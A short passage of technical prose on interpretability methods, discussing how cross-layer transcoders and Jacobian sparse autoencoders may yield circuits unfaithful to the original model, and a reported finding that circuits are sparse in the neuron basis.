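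Replacement models avoid retraining the original. Jacobian sparse autoencoders, for example, learn features whose effects on one another are sparse. But the resulting circuit belongs to the replacement, which may compute the same output differently from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known circuit, where the transcoder turned a computation of several steps into a sum of single steps. The direct path from "large" to "small" also comes from a cross-layer transcoder, so it could be partly an artefact of this kind.

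Sparse training may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that circuits traced through the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse as those traced through the features of sparse autoencoders. This result is about neurons, so the connections between heads may not be equally sparse.
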